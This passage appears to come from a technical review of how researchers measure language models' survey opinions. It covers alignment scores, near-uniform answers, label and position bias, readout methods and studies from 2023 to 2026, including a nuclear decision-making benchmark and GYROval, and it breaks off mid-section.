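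GPT-4's apparent lead over the other models is uncertain because its classifier had at most 1,000 forms to learn from, while the classifier for each of the other models had up to 200,000. Classifiers usually improve with more data, so a larger sample of GPT-4's answers might have raised the accuracy above 92%.

A classifier can also reach high accuracy when a model's answers to individual questions are close to people's, because small differences add up over a long form. If people answer 25 unrelated yes-or-no questions 80 to 20 and a model answers them 50 to 50, the best classifier is right 65% of the time from a single answer and about 95% of the time from all 25.

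A model could match the census on every question and still fail the test by combining answers in unrealistic ways, such as making military service as common among children as among pensioners. The models' answers to individual questions already differed from the census, so the classifier probably used those differences. Its accuracy alone doesn't show how much unrealistic combinations contributed.

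The researchers ran the same test on an election survey, partly because an earlier study had reached a more favourable conclusion. In 2022, Argyle and colleagues had proposed "silicon sampling", which uses a language model to produce artificial survey respondents. They took 12 questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies and had GPT-3 predict each real respondent's answer to one question from that person's answers to all the others. For some questions, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time.

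Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead started with a blank form, so the models saw only their own earlier answers. The classifier distinguished the completed forms from those of real respondents with at least 99% accuracy, which puts the distance at 0.98 or more. Filling one gap in a real person's questionnaire is much easier than inventing a realistic person, since the other answers already contain most of the information about that person. However, the two studies did not use the same models. The blank-form test left out GPT-3 and OpenAI's other models, so some of the contrast could come from the choice of model.

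## How near-uniform answers distort scores of whose opinions a model shares

Researchers often compare a model's survey answers with those of different groups, such as liberals and conservatives, and rank the groups by an alignment score. If the model's answers are split almost evenly among the options, the ranking mostly reflects how divided each group is, not which answers its members favor.

### How the score works

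Santurkar and colleagues number the options along their scale, so a four-point question runs from 1 to 4. For each question, they take the Wasserstein distance (WD) between the model's answers and the group's, and divide it by N − 1, the largest possible distance with N options. The score is 1 minus this figure, averaged over all the questions in the set Q:

score = (1/|Q|) × Σ [1 − WD(model, group) / (N − 1)]

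A score of 1 means the two distributions match on every question. With two options, the distance is the difference in shares. If a model assigns 80% to "Yes" and 60% of a group say "Yes", the distance is 0.20 and the score is 0.80.

This formula favors a model that splits its probability evenly across the options. Such a model never scores below 0.5, even against a group whose members all choose the same end of the scale, while a model that puts all its probability on one option can score 0. On a yes/no question where 60% of a group say "Yes", a model that always answers "Yes" scores 0.60 and an even split scores 0.90. Always choosing the majority's answer scores higher than an even split only when the majority is larger than 75%.

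This may partly explain why Santurkar and colleagues found lower scores for models trained on human feedback. Across five ideological groups, text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72, while ada, a base model with 350 million parameters, scored between 0.79 and 0.82. Ada had the highest score of all nine models for nearly every group in the study, probably because spread-out answers raise the score rather than because the smallest base model reflected American opinion best. The researchers also found that text-davinci-003's concentrated answers came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates.

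### Why an even split looks closest to divided groups

Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between "Yes" and "No", and a researcher compares it with three groups:

| Group's answers | KL divergence from model to group (bits) | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| 55% Yes, 45% No | 0.007 | 0.95 |
| 90% Yes, 10% No | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 10% Yes, 90% No | 0.74 | 0.60 |

On either measure, the model seems to share the views of the 55–45 group. The other two groups hold opposite opinions but get identical scores. The researcher could have produced this ranking without running a model, because it depends only on the groups' own answers.

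The ranking always follows the groups' entropy when there are two options, but the link is looser when there are more. A uniform model has an infinite KL divergence to any group that leaves an option unchosen, however evenly the group divides over the rest. The Wasserstein distance also depends on where the answers lie on the scale. On a four-point scale, a group that splits evenly between the two middle options or between the two ends scores 0.83 against a uniform model. A group that splits evenly between the first two options has the same entropy but scores only 0.67. Uniform answers therefore look closest to groups whose answers balance around the middle of the scale, and these are often, though not always, the most divided groups.

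Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a roughly linear relation in all their surveys between the entropy of a group's answers and how closely models appeared to match that group. In the census data, each model's divergence from a subgroup fell as the subgroup's entropy rose. In the American Trends Panel, the alignment scores of the largest openly available models rose with the entropy of the American groups, and in the Global Attitudes and World Values surveys they rose with the entropy of the national populations.

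The relation generally also appeared before they corrected for answer order, even though a model that nearly always answers "A" is far from uniform. Suppose a model puts 95% on "A" and sees a two-option question in both orders. Its KL divergence averages 0.72 bits to the 55–45 group and 1.45 bits to the 90–10 group. This gap of 0.73 bits is the same as for a uniform model. Averaging the answers over both orders lowers the divergence to every group by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking of the groups. A real questionnaire has only one order per question, but the majority's answer comes first on some questions and last on others, which has a similar effect over many questions.

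The correction does change comparisons between models, because it removes most of the differences in alignment between them.

### Rereading the OpinionQA results

Santurkar's group reported that all the base models aligned most with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Roman Catholic. They suggested that the models might imitate similar pools of writers because all were trained on snapshots of the internet. They also reported that all the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65 and widowed people.

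Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked how evenly these groups' answers to the same polls were spread across the options. Low-income people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics were closest to uniform among the income, ideology and religion groups. People over 65 and widowed people were furthest from uniform among the age and marital-status groups. A respondent who chose almost evenly among the options would therefore produce much the same ranking, so the ranking doesn't have to be explained by who writes on the internet. This also explains why base models from two different companies are similar.

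The differences in score are small enough to make this plausible. For ada, the score was 0.833 for people earning less than $30,000 and 0.807 for those earning $100,000 or more. This gap of 0.026 is equivalent to moving 2.6% of the probability from one end of the scale to the other. The ranking by religion is also less clear than the summary suggests. People who described their religion as "nothing in particular" scored higher than Protestants with all four base models, and higher than every other religious group with two of them.

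The reinterpretation is indirect, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not run OpinionQA's commercial models on these polls. They inferred it from the spread of the human answers and the behaviour of other models, and they claim to explain only part of the earlier findings. Base models might still have absorbed the views of low-income Americans, but the alignment scores are poor evidence of this because the income groups would rank in the same order for a model with no views.

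### Preference training and three exceptions

Santurkar and colleagues found a different pattern in OpenAI's tuned models, whose answers were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. These groups resemble the crowdworkers OpenAI described in its paper on InstructGPT, an earlier tuned model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest the shift could instead be an artefact of label and position bias.

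Their evidence comes from three exceptions to the entropy relation. On the American Trends Panel, the alignment scores of Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models did not follow the groups' entropy before correction. These three models had the most pre-training compute in the study. The researchers describe alignment after correction as a proxy for group entropy in all the models and surveys they considered, so the exceptions seem to have depended on the order of the options.

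The published result fits at least two explanations of why the relation returned. The models may have followed labels with high confidence, in which case the Wasserstein distance, unlike the KL divergence, can lose its link to entropy. For example, a model that puts 95% on "A" in both orders is on average 0.45 away from both the 55–45 group and the 90–10 group. Averaging the model's answers over the two orders before measuring the distance makes them almost even and restores the link. Alternatively, the models may have had real leanings, which the plain average flattened.

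For OpenAI's models, Santurkar and colleagues' own robustness check provides better evidence. They repeated the analysis with the options of each question in one random order, the same for every model. These are some of the scores:

| Model and option order | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada, original | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| ada, shuffled | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.787 |
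| text-davinci-002, original | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.767 |
| text-davinci-002, shuffled | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.727 |
| text-davinci-003, original | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| text-davinci-003, shuffled | 0.639 | 0.687 | 0.708 |

Shuffling the answers widened the gap between liberals and very conservative people, from 0.060 to 0.069 for text-davinci-003 and from 0.033 to 0.055 for text-davinci-002. If the liberal lean came from a preference for certain letters or positions, shuffling should have weakened it, because the favoured letter would then stand for liberal and conservative answers more or less at random. For text-davinci-003, the lead of postgraduates over people who had not finished high school also grew, from 0.032 to 0.039. The lead of the highest income group over the lowest was smaller, at 0.016 before shuffling and 0.018 after.

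Group entropy doesn't explain the liberal lean of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 either. All four base models scored higher with very conservative people than with very liberal people, in both the original and the shuffled order. If the base models' answers are close to even, then evenly spread answers should score slightly higher with conservatives. A lean that remains after shuffling across about 1,500 questions probably has something to do with the questions' content. The claim that preference training moved OpenAI's models towards liberal and educated groups is therefore considerably better supported than the claims about base models.

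The same check cannot support the base-model findings, because a respondent that spreads its answers evenly across the options gives the same ranking whatever their order. People over 65 again had the lowest score of any age group, this time with all nine models. The published results do not include marital status, so they do not test the finding about widowed people.

### When group entropy stops explaining the ranking

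The entropy explanation depends on the model's adjusted answers being close to uniform. The next table gives the KL divergence in bits from four imaginary models to the same three groups as before:

| Model's answers (Yes–No) | Group 55–45 | Group 90–10 | Group 10–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.007 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 60–40 | 0.007 | 0.45 | 1.08 |
| 75–25 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 1.72 |
| 90–10 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 2.54 |

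A 60–40 lean is enough to separate the two opposite groups, but the divided group still ranks first. The 90–10 group overtakes it once the model gives "Yes" slightly more than 75%. A researcher can therefore learn something about direction from a weak lean, but the overall ranking will favour divided groups until the model's answers are fairly one-sided on many questions.

The explanation seems to fail for GPT-3.5-Turbo. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) prompted the model to answer as members of different demographic groups and tested whether its answers differed significantly from those of the real groups. The more divided people were on a question, the more groups the model failed to match, and on the most divisive questions it failed to match nearly all of them. A model that gave near-uniform answers would have done best on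 those questions. The study compares questions rather than ranking groups, but it is good evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were not near-uniform, at least with such prompts.

### Uniform baselines in studies from 2025 and 2026

A researcher can check for this problem by scoring an imaginary uniform respondent against every group. This scoring requires no queries to a model. If the groups rank in the same order for the uniform respondent as for the model, the ranking provides little information about the model.

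Some newer studies include such a baseline. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, reports total variation distances from people's answers. The average was 0.348 for the uniform baseline, 0.209 for GPT-4.1 and 0.191 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models came closer to people's answers than an even split did, so not every later model behaves like the base models of 2023. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that tuned models could also do worse than the baseline. When they sampled individual answers from three tuned models, the average distance was between 0.372 and 0.458, compared with 0.271 for the uniform baseline. They attribute this to repetitive answers, which are the opposite problem to near-uniformity.

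In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and measured how far each model's most frequent answer was from that of each of about 50,000 people. For a distance score like this, an imaginary respondent who always chooses the middle of the scale plays a similar role to a uniform distribution, because it looks closest to people who avoid extreme answers. The researchers included this respondent as a baseline and found that groups differ in how extreme their answers are, but that these differences do not explain the overall pattern.

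The models agreed more with richer and more educated people and with those in more Western countries. This resembles what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models, and the midpoint baseline makes the finding more convincing. But Wightman and colleagues kept every scale in its original direction, so a bias toward one end of the scale could still have affected the scores.

Other studies don't use a uniform baseline. In their main comparison of answer distributions, Williams and colleagues used Phi-3-mini without a persona as the baseline. Adding personas and training the model further on Reddit posts each generally brought the answers closer to those of the intended groups. But the extra training made the answers more varied, and greater spread alone can improve a Wasserstein score when a model's answers start out too concentrated. A uniform baseline would help show how much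 of the gain came from spread. It matters less for the personas, which made the answers less varied and still improved the match for nine of the ten groups.

The baseline also matters less when researchers compare two groups that are about equally divided. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) uses the OpinionQA score with first-token probabilities and subtracts the score for Republicans from the score for Democrats. The difference was +0.047 for GPT-4.1 and ranged from −0.005 to +0.012 for the four base models in OpinionQA, so near-uniform answers are unlikely to produce a gap as large as GPT-4.1's. Label and position bias could still contribute to it.

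Using several distance measures does not solve the problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance alongside a Wasserstein score. All three would place a model that splits its answers evenly between two options equally far from a group that splits 90–10 and a group that splits 10–90.

A more direct test is whether a model reproduces the differences between groups. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scores this separately from how close a model comes to a group's typical answers. In 295 of 4,440 subgroup scores, closeness was at least 0.85 but fidelity was 0.10 or less, meaning the model came near the centre of the subgroup but recovered little of the pattern of differences within it. *Beyond Averages* (2026) also found that models reproduced the pattern of average responses across conditions reasonably well but not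 the full distributions, and recommends comparing those distributions with explicit baselines.

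## Evidence that a signal survives in newer models and other answer formats

The near-even answers come from models released no later than 2024, and they appear most clearly in base models. GPT-4 already departed slightly from this pattern. To test a newer model, researchers need to ask questions that have no correct answer, randomize the order of the options, and count the answers by content. The studies from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how well they meet these conditions, and most of their usable results come from instruction-tuned models.

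### Nuclear decisions with shuffled options

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) meets all three conditions. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios in which a state faces a decision about nuclear weapons, and asked models to recommend one of two to five courses of action. They varied the states and added framing sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times at temperature 1. The researchers shuffled the options before every run and converted the chosen letter back to the course of action, so their percentages are adjusted responses, estimated from a random sample of option orders.

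In one of the four subject areas, the answers are far from even. When asked whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, three models advised against it every time, and the other five did so about 99% of the time or more. The normalised entropy of these answers is below 0.1, compared with about 1 for the base models on the census. A preference for a letter or position could not produce this result, because each option came first in about half of the prompts.

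The escalation scenarios offer five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Normalised entropy, calculated from the published shares, runs from 0.73 for ERNIE 4.5 to 0.87 for GLM-4.7. Pooling many scenarios raises these figures, so the answers to a single scenario must on average be less spread out. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Choosing uniformly at random would give 40% for any state.

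Jensen and colleagues also counted the answers by the place of the chosen option. These are the shares in per cent:

| Model | Escalation: 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Arms control: 2nd of 2 | Non-proliferation: 3rd of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.1 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 54.7 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.9 | 18.2 | 19.6 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 52.5 | 36.7 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 33.9 |
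| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 19.1 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 49.9 | 33.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 22.2 | 17.9 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 51.0 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 61.8 | 36.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.9 | 21.6 | 22.3 | 18.6 | 16.5 | 65.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.6 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 20.5 | 22.7 | 63.3 | 38.7 |
| Equal shares | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

On escalation, the effects are small and have no common direction. In the other two columns, most models lean towards the last option, as in the 2025 studies that reversed ordered scales. Each letter always appeared in the same position, so the lean could be towards the letter or the position.

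The researchers conclude that position is not a major cause for concern. That is reasonable for their totals, because shuffling spreads the effect over all the options, but it understates the effect on the arms control questions. A model that chooses the second of two options 65.3% of the time is, on average, about 30 percentage points more likely to choose an option when it comes second than when it comes first. The gap is 27 points for Qwen3, 24 for GPT-5.2 and roughly zero for Gemini. A researcher who used only one order could have reported a very different willingness to cooperate.

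The order of the options changed between runs, so frequent agreement across runs is good evidence that the options' content influenced the answers. Llama's five answers named the same action for 49% of arms control prompts, compared with the 6% expected if it had chosen by position alone. Across all models, the five answers agreed on 43% of escalation prompts, compared with the 0.2% expected from random choice.

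Option order could still explain most of Llama's inconsistency. If Llama picked the second option regardless of content in 31% of its answers, and otherwise always gave the same content-based answer to a prompt, its five runs would agree on about 44% of prompts, close to the actual 49%. The same calculation for ERNIE predicts 61%, but its runs agreed on only 48%, so sampling randomness probably played a larger part in ERNIE's inconsistency.

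The scenarios have the model advise a government rather than give its own view, and they include far more context than a typical poll question. The study shows that averaging over orders does not in general make newer models' answers uniform, but it does not establish how those models would answer the census or the American Trends Panel.

### Stable rankings in GYROval

*GYROval*, from September 2026, is closer to a values survey. It has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible actions. Half contrast sacred with secular values, and half contrast obedience with emancipation. A model's score is the share of its answers on the secular or emancipative side. The researchers tested twenty models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and overall scores ranged from 0.551 to 0.839.

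The scores depended heavily on the scenario. The average was 0.573 when the model had to act as someone's agent and 0.797 when it judged another person's behaviour. It was 0.549 on scientific themes and 0.756 on family themes. Both gaps exceed 20% of the scale.

The researchers then checked whether the models kept their places relative to one another. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every condition and averages 1/m for random rankings under m conditions. W converts to the average rank correlation between pairs of conditions:

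average rank correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

| What varied | Conditions (m) | W, emancipative | W, secular | Rank correlation, emancipative | Rank correlation, secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Language (English or Russian) | 2 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

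All of these values are well above chance, and the researchers conclude that the rankings are preserved. That is a fair description for language and temperature, but it is too strong for role, where a rank correlation of 0.35 allows large changes in rank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, but T-Lite, a small Russian model, moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative scale.

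A bigger problem is that the main run showed every model each pair of options in one fixed order. The researchers justify this with a pilot study that used both orders and found no substantial effect, but they have no record of the pilot's models, number of scenarios or effect sizes. A word-based rule could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of them that option came second. A model biased toward the second option will therefore look secular and emancipative.

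Such a preference would also make the rankings look stable, because it would probably persist through changes of role, theme, language and temperature. The second option was slightly longer on average (73 characters against 68) and more cautiously worded. The researchers plan to run both orders for some of the models, but this would not remove a preference for longer or more cautious wording.

The differences in scores between roles are better evidence of a signal than the stability of the rankings. A constant preference for the second option could raise all of a model's scores, but it could not make them differ between roles. Sonar Pro, a model from Perplexity, chose the second option 35% of the time as an agent and 68% of the time as a judge of other people's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 79% and 88% across roles.

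### A comparison with exam questions

Option order can have almost no effect on newer models' answers to questions they can solve. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the entrance exam for American law schools, once in the original order and once with the five options shuffled. Between the two runs, the six large models switched between right and wrong on 0.5% (GPT-5) to 6.2% (QwQ-32B) of the questions, and the two small models did so on 25% and 30%.

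These figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so the models changed their choices at least this often. Even in the original order, when Ku asked the small models the same questions five times, they gave five identical answers on only 35% and 45% of them. Their accuracy barely changed when the options moved, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Much of their switching therefore looks random, and at most some of it looks like a response to order.

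The large models scored between 93% and 99% on the exam questions, but opinion questions have no correct answer. GPT-5 switched between right and wrong answers on 0.5% of those exam questions, but GPT-5.2, a later model in the same series, was 24 percentage points more likely to choose an arms control option when it was listed second.

### Answers with almost no spread

Some models give practically the same answer every time, the opposite problem from a near-even split. In 2023, Park and colleagues reported that an early GPT-3.5 model gave uniform answers across repeated runs to questions on which people differ, as if each had a correct answer. When they reversed the options, 66.7% of these uniform answers persisted. The rest evidently depended on the order, so the same model's answers can look uniform before the correction and split after it.

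In more recent work on poll questions, Kang found similar rigidity in a small Qwen3 model, and Grief-Albert and colleagues found it in the three tuned models they sampled.

In *GYROval*, the median model gave the same answer in about 99.5% of the repeated runs, and six models never varied. This consistency is only weak evidence of strong preferences, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always output its most probable token. A model with a 51–49 preference would therefore give the same answer all thirty times, just as one with a 99–1 preference would.

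The second temperature is more informative. Eleven of the models also answered at the temperature their developer recommends, and none of their scores changed significantly. Consider a model that scores 0.70 at temperature zero but puts only 55% of its probability on its preferred option each time. Sampling at temperature 1 would lower its score to

0.70 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.52

Even at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens a 55–45 preference to about 60–40, the score would fall to 0.54. With 112 scenarios for each scale, the researchers could have detected a drop of that size. Unless the recommended temperatures were very low, most of the eleven models probably had much stronger preferences than 55–45. Because the option order was fixed, some of that strength could come from a preference for a position in the list.

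Sampling a few written replies can make a model's answers look even less varied than they are. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, point out that an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five replies at a temperature of 0.7. That temperature cuts the option's chance to about 4% per reply. A researcher who sampled five replies would therefore usually record a 90–10 preference as unanimous.

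The unanimous advice against acquiring nuclear weapons is harder to dismiss as an artifact, because those models answered at temperature 1 with shuffled options. However, Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, so it is unclear whether experts would also have been unanimous.

### Three ways of scoring the same question

The choice of readout can also make answers look more even or more one-sided. Wang and colleagues found that first tokens and written replies often disagree, so the replies may not divide evenly when the first tokens split evenly between the letters.

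Shen and colleagues compared three readouts on 206 questions from the World Values Survey: the first-token readout, a score for the whole answer (such as "A. Strongly agree"), and a count of the choices in ten written replies. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and came mainly from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The researchers varied the wording of the prompt, reversed the assignment of labels to options, and replaced the letters with other labels.

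All three readouts gave noticeably different results after these changes, though results from larger models changed less. Scoring the whole answer was the most stable method when the labels changed. Written replies were more stable than first tokens in the Llama and Qwen families, but neither readout had a consistent advantage when the prompt wording changed.

Part of the stability of whole-answer scoring comes from its formula. The method gives each option a share proportional to the inverse of its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For an answer of L tokens with total probability P,

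1 / perplexity = P^(1/L)

Taking the root makes the options' probabilities more equal. If two four-token answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their roots are 0.95 and 0.67, and the recorded response is 59% to 41%. Normalised entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.98. This flattening also tends to shrink differences between prompts, so a smaller shift does not by itself mean a more reliable answer. However, flattening does not change which of two equally long answers is more probable, so it cannot fully explain why the leading answer was also more stable.

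The other two readouts can also make answers look evenly spread. When a written reply contained no valid option, the researchers counted it equally towards all the options, so a model that always refuses gets a uniform distribution even though it never expressed indifference between them. The first-token readout can go wrong because "A" and "A" with a space before it are different tokens. In some cases, reading the wrong one changed the leading answer on more than half of the questions. The researchers avoided this error by considering both.

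The study also contains indirect evidence that base models of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generation still gave near-even answers, but it does not report their entropy. The base models' leading answer changed more often than that of the tuned versions, although their probabilities generally shifted less. Shen and colleagues infer that the options had similar probabilities, so a small shift was enough to change which one ranked first.

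The researchers note that a readout that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but useless, so they tested whether the answers responded to relevant information. Naming a country in the prompt brought nearly all the models closer to that country's survey results. First-token probabilities usually improved the most, while the written replies of some models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, changed much less. A first-token readout can therefore detect a response to context that a small sample of replies misses.

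They also asked the models to rate actions, such as taking in elderly parents, in everyday situations related to the survey questions. In most cases, the correlation between a model's survey answers and its ratings was only 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4-turbo wrote the situations, and some may not capture the intended value well, but the result gives little support for using survey answers to predict what a model will recommend.

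### Ratings, choices and free text

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used the same 5,144 situations for three tasks, in which a model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs shown in both orders, and wrote its own response. The study tested 35 configurations of openly available models, 15 of them base models. Many configurations, especially base models, did not produce enough usable answers, so the results mostly describe tuned models.

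In the paired choices, A-bias differed significantly from zero in all 18 configurations with enough data and ranged from −0.11 to +0.16. Ten configurations were biased towards "A" and eight against it.

Despite this bias, the models' choices were still related to their ratings. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half. The relation was positive in all 17 configurations where the researchers could measure it, and it met their stricter reporting criteria in 10, all instruction-tuned. Because every pair appeared in both orders, a preference for one position could not have produced the relation.

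The models also strongly preferred their own earlier response to the prepared alternatives. The researchers scored a comparison as +1 if the model's own response won in both orders, −1 if the alternative won in both, and 0 if the choice changed with the order. The median average score was 0.79, so the model's own response must have won in both orders at least 79% of the time. Content therefore had a large effect, but this may reflect a preference for familiar wording more than stable values.

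Agreement was weaker when the researchers turned the answers into rankings of ten basic values, such as security and self-direction. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. According to *GYROval*, the same study found a correlation of 0.04, based on 14 configurations, between free text and a separate 40-item values questionnaire.

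The figure of 0.04 cannot be attributed to format alone, because the subject changed too. The questionnaire uses short portraits of people instead of the situations from the other tasks. The free text was also hard to score. The main method found a value in only 53% of the responses, and scoring methods agreed only partly. Such noise lowers any correlation. No configuration had enough scored text to meet the researchers' standard for claiming that ratings and free answers share a profile.

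In one case, GLM-4.7's answers differed across the three tasks. It gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but in the paired choices a different response won all eight comparisons. When it wrote its own response, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. Averaging the three results would produce a profile that matches none of them.

A forced choice can also hide a qualified answer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control and proposed conditional cooperation each time. In the main experiment, Llama recommended cooperation in 52% of its arms control answers and Qwen3 in 48%. These near-even splits may partly reflect a conditional position that neither option offered.

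Free-text answers avoid this restriction but have to be classified. When Liu and colleagues extended their stance experiment to nine models, none recovered more than 70% of the assigned stances from the written arguments with the standard prompts. GPT-5.4 recovered "Agree strongly" 99.6% of the time and "Disagree strongly" 98.2%, but "Agree" only 14.7% and "Disagree" 13.6%. A check with human readers on one topic suggested that errors arose in both writing and reading the arguments. A study that relies on a model to classify free text may therefore report firmer opinions than the model would choose from a scale.

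Rating scales have another problem that shuffling cannot fix. *GYROval* cites work by Meyer and colleagues on 56 instruction-tuned models and 29 psychological questionnaires. Such questionnaires often include statements with opposite meanings. People's answers to the two kinds of statement were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), but models' answers were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's.

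A model that tends to agree with any statement will choose "Agree" wherever it appears. Averaging over option orders preserves this tendency because it depends on the option's content. The adjusted response will then be clearly uneven and contain a residual signal, even if the model would agree just as readily with the opposite statement.

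## Whether a near-uniform answer means there is no opinion

When a model's adjusted response is close to an even split, the simplest explanation is that the model has no preference between the options. Four other explanations are also possible. Label bias may hide a preference, or the model may reproduce the views of a population of writers who disagree. The prompt may leave out something the answer depends on, such as who is answering. The developer may also have trained the model to stay balanced on contested questions.

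These explanations can be told apart only by changing the question:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no preference | Even answers in log-odds as well as in plain averages | Average the log-odds, or offer a neutral option |
| Label bias hides a preference | The same letter whichever option carries it | Swap the labels and compare the answers question by question |
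| The model reproduces writers who disagree | Even answers only where people disagree | Ask questions with agreed answers in the same format |
| The prompt lacks context | One-sided answers once the prompt supplies it | Describe the respondent, or offer "not enough information" |
| Training taught the model to stay balanced | Neutral or two-sided replies that the base model does not give | Offer a neutral option, or ask for an open answer |

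More than one explanation can be true of the same model, and the small base models of 2023 may need a different explanation from a commercial assistant of 2026.

### Non-attitudes in people

Survey researchers found a similar problem with human respondents. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews in which the same people answered the same political questions several times over four years. Many changed sides from one interview to the next, as if at random. Converse concluded that a large part of the public had no real attitude on these issues and chose an answer to oblige the interviewer. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

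In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) instead attributed nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers to vague questions and vague answer categories, based on his estimate of how much that vagueness would make answers vary. According to Zaller and Feldman (1992), Achen and others hold that people have stable "true attitudes" and that measurement error makes their answers fluctuate.

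The dispute has lasted partly because both accounts can fit the same figures. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% changed their answer, whereas random answers would give 50%. A rate of 23% would result if 46% of people tossed a coin and the rest never wavered, or if everybody had a view and reported it correctly 87% of the time.

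A third interview would not distinguish the two accounts, because about 65% of people would give the same answer all three times under either one. After ten interviews, 54% would never have changed their answer under the first account, compared with 24% under the second. These figures are calculated from the 23%. But people would remember being asked ten times, which is one reason nobody has settled the matter this way.

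Jenke and King find both explanations insufficient. Better wording did not significantly reduce answer changes in any of the four questions where they tested it, and they trace much of the instability to randomness in human decision-making. Researchers therefore still dispute how much of Converse's result measurement error explains, although few now accept that most people who change their answers have no preferences.

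The comparison only partly applies to models. A base model that gives two options 50% each and answers by random draw behaves like one of Converse's random respondents. But researchers who can read the probabilities don't need to infer them from repeated interviews. Temperature zero also hides how strong a preference is, so a stable answer at that setting is much weaker evidence of an attitude than a stable answer from a person.

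The measurement error also differs, because vague questions may scatter people's answers in both directions, whereas label bias pushes a model's answers the same way every time. A model that always answers "A" never changes its answer to an identical prompt, so it looks like a person with firm views. If the researcher swaps the labels, the content of its choice changes every time, while random answers would change only half the time. Over many questions, a change rate well above 50% is a sign of label bias, since random answering could not produce it.

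Achen's objection also assumes there is a person with an attitude that the question fails to capture. The assistant that an instruction-tuned model plays may be roughly comparable to such a person, but a base model's answers may not come from any single respondent.

### Swapping the labels question by question

Averaging the log-odds can reveal a preference that the plain average hides, but it requires probabilities that are not available for most commercial models. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) uses a check that needs only the answer letter the model writes.

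They wrote 18 dilemmas, each with two defensible options, and put them in Korean to nine commercial models. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, with the labels swapped in half of the runs. They summarised the answers with a concentration index:

concentration = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

Here P is the share of answers that favour one of the options. The index is 1 if the model always chooses the same content and 0 if every dilemma ends in an even split. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, and because each option was labelled "B" in half the runs, P was 0.5. On the same dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed and chose the same content 93% of the time.

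Won and colleagues then counted the dilemmas that each model answered with mostly the same letter under both labelings. They call these dilemmas position-locked, but each letter kept the same position throughout, so the model could have been favoring either the letter or the position. A model that answered by coin toss would also appear locked on about 34% of dilemmas. Twenty tosses under each labeling produce a majority for one letter with probability 0.824, and the two majorities favor the same letter half the time, which gives 0.824² / 2 = 0.34.

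They measured three models again through other routes:

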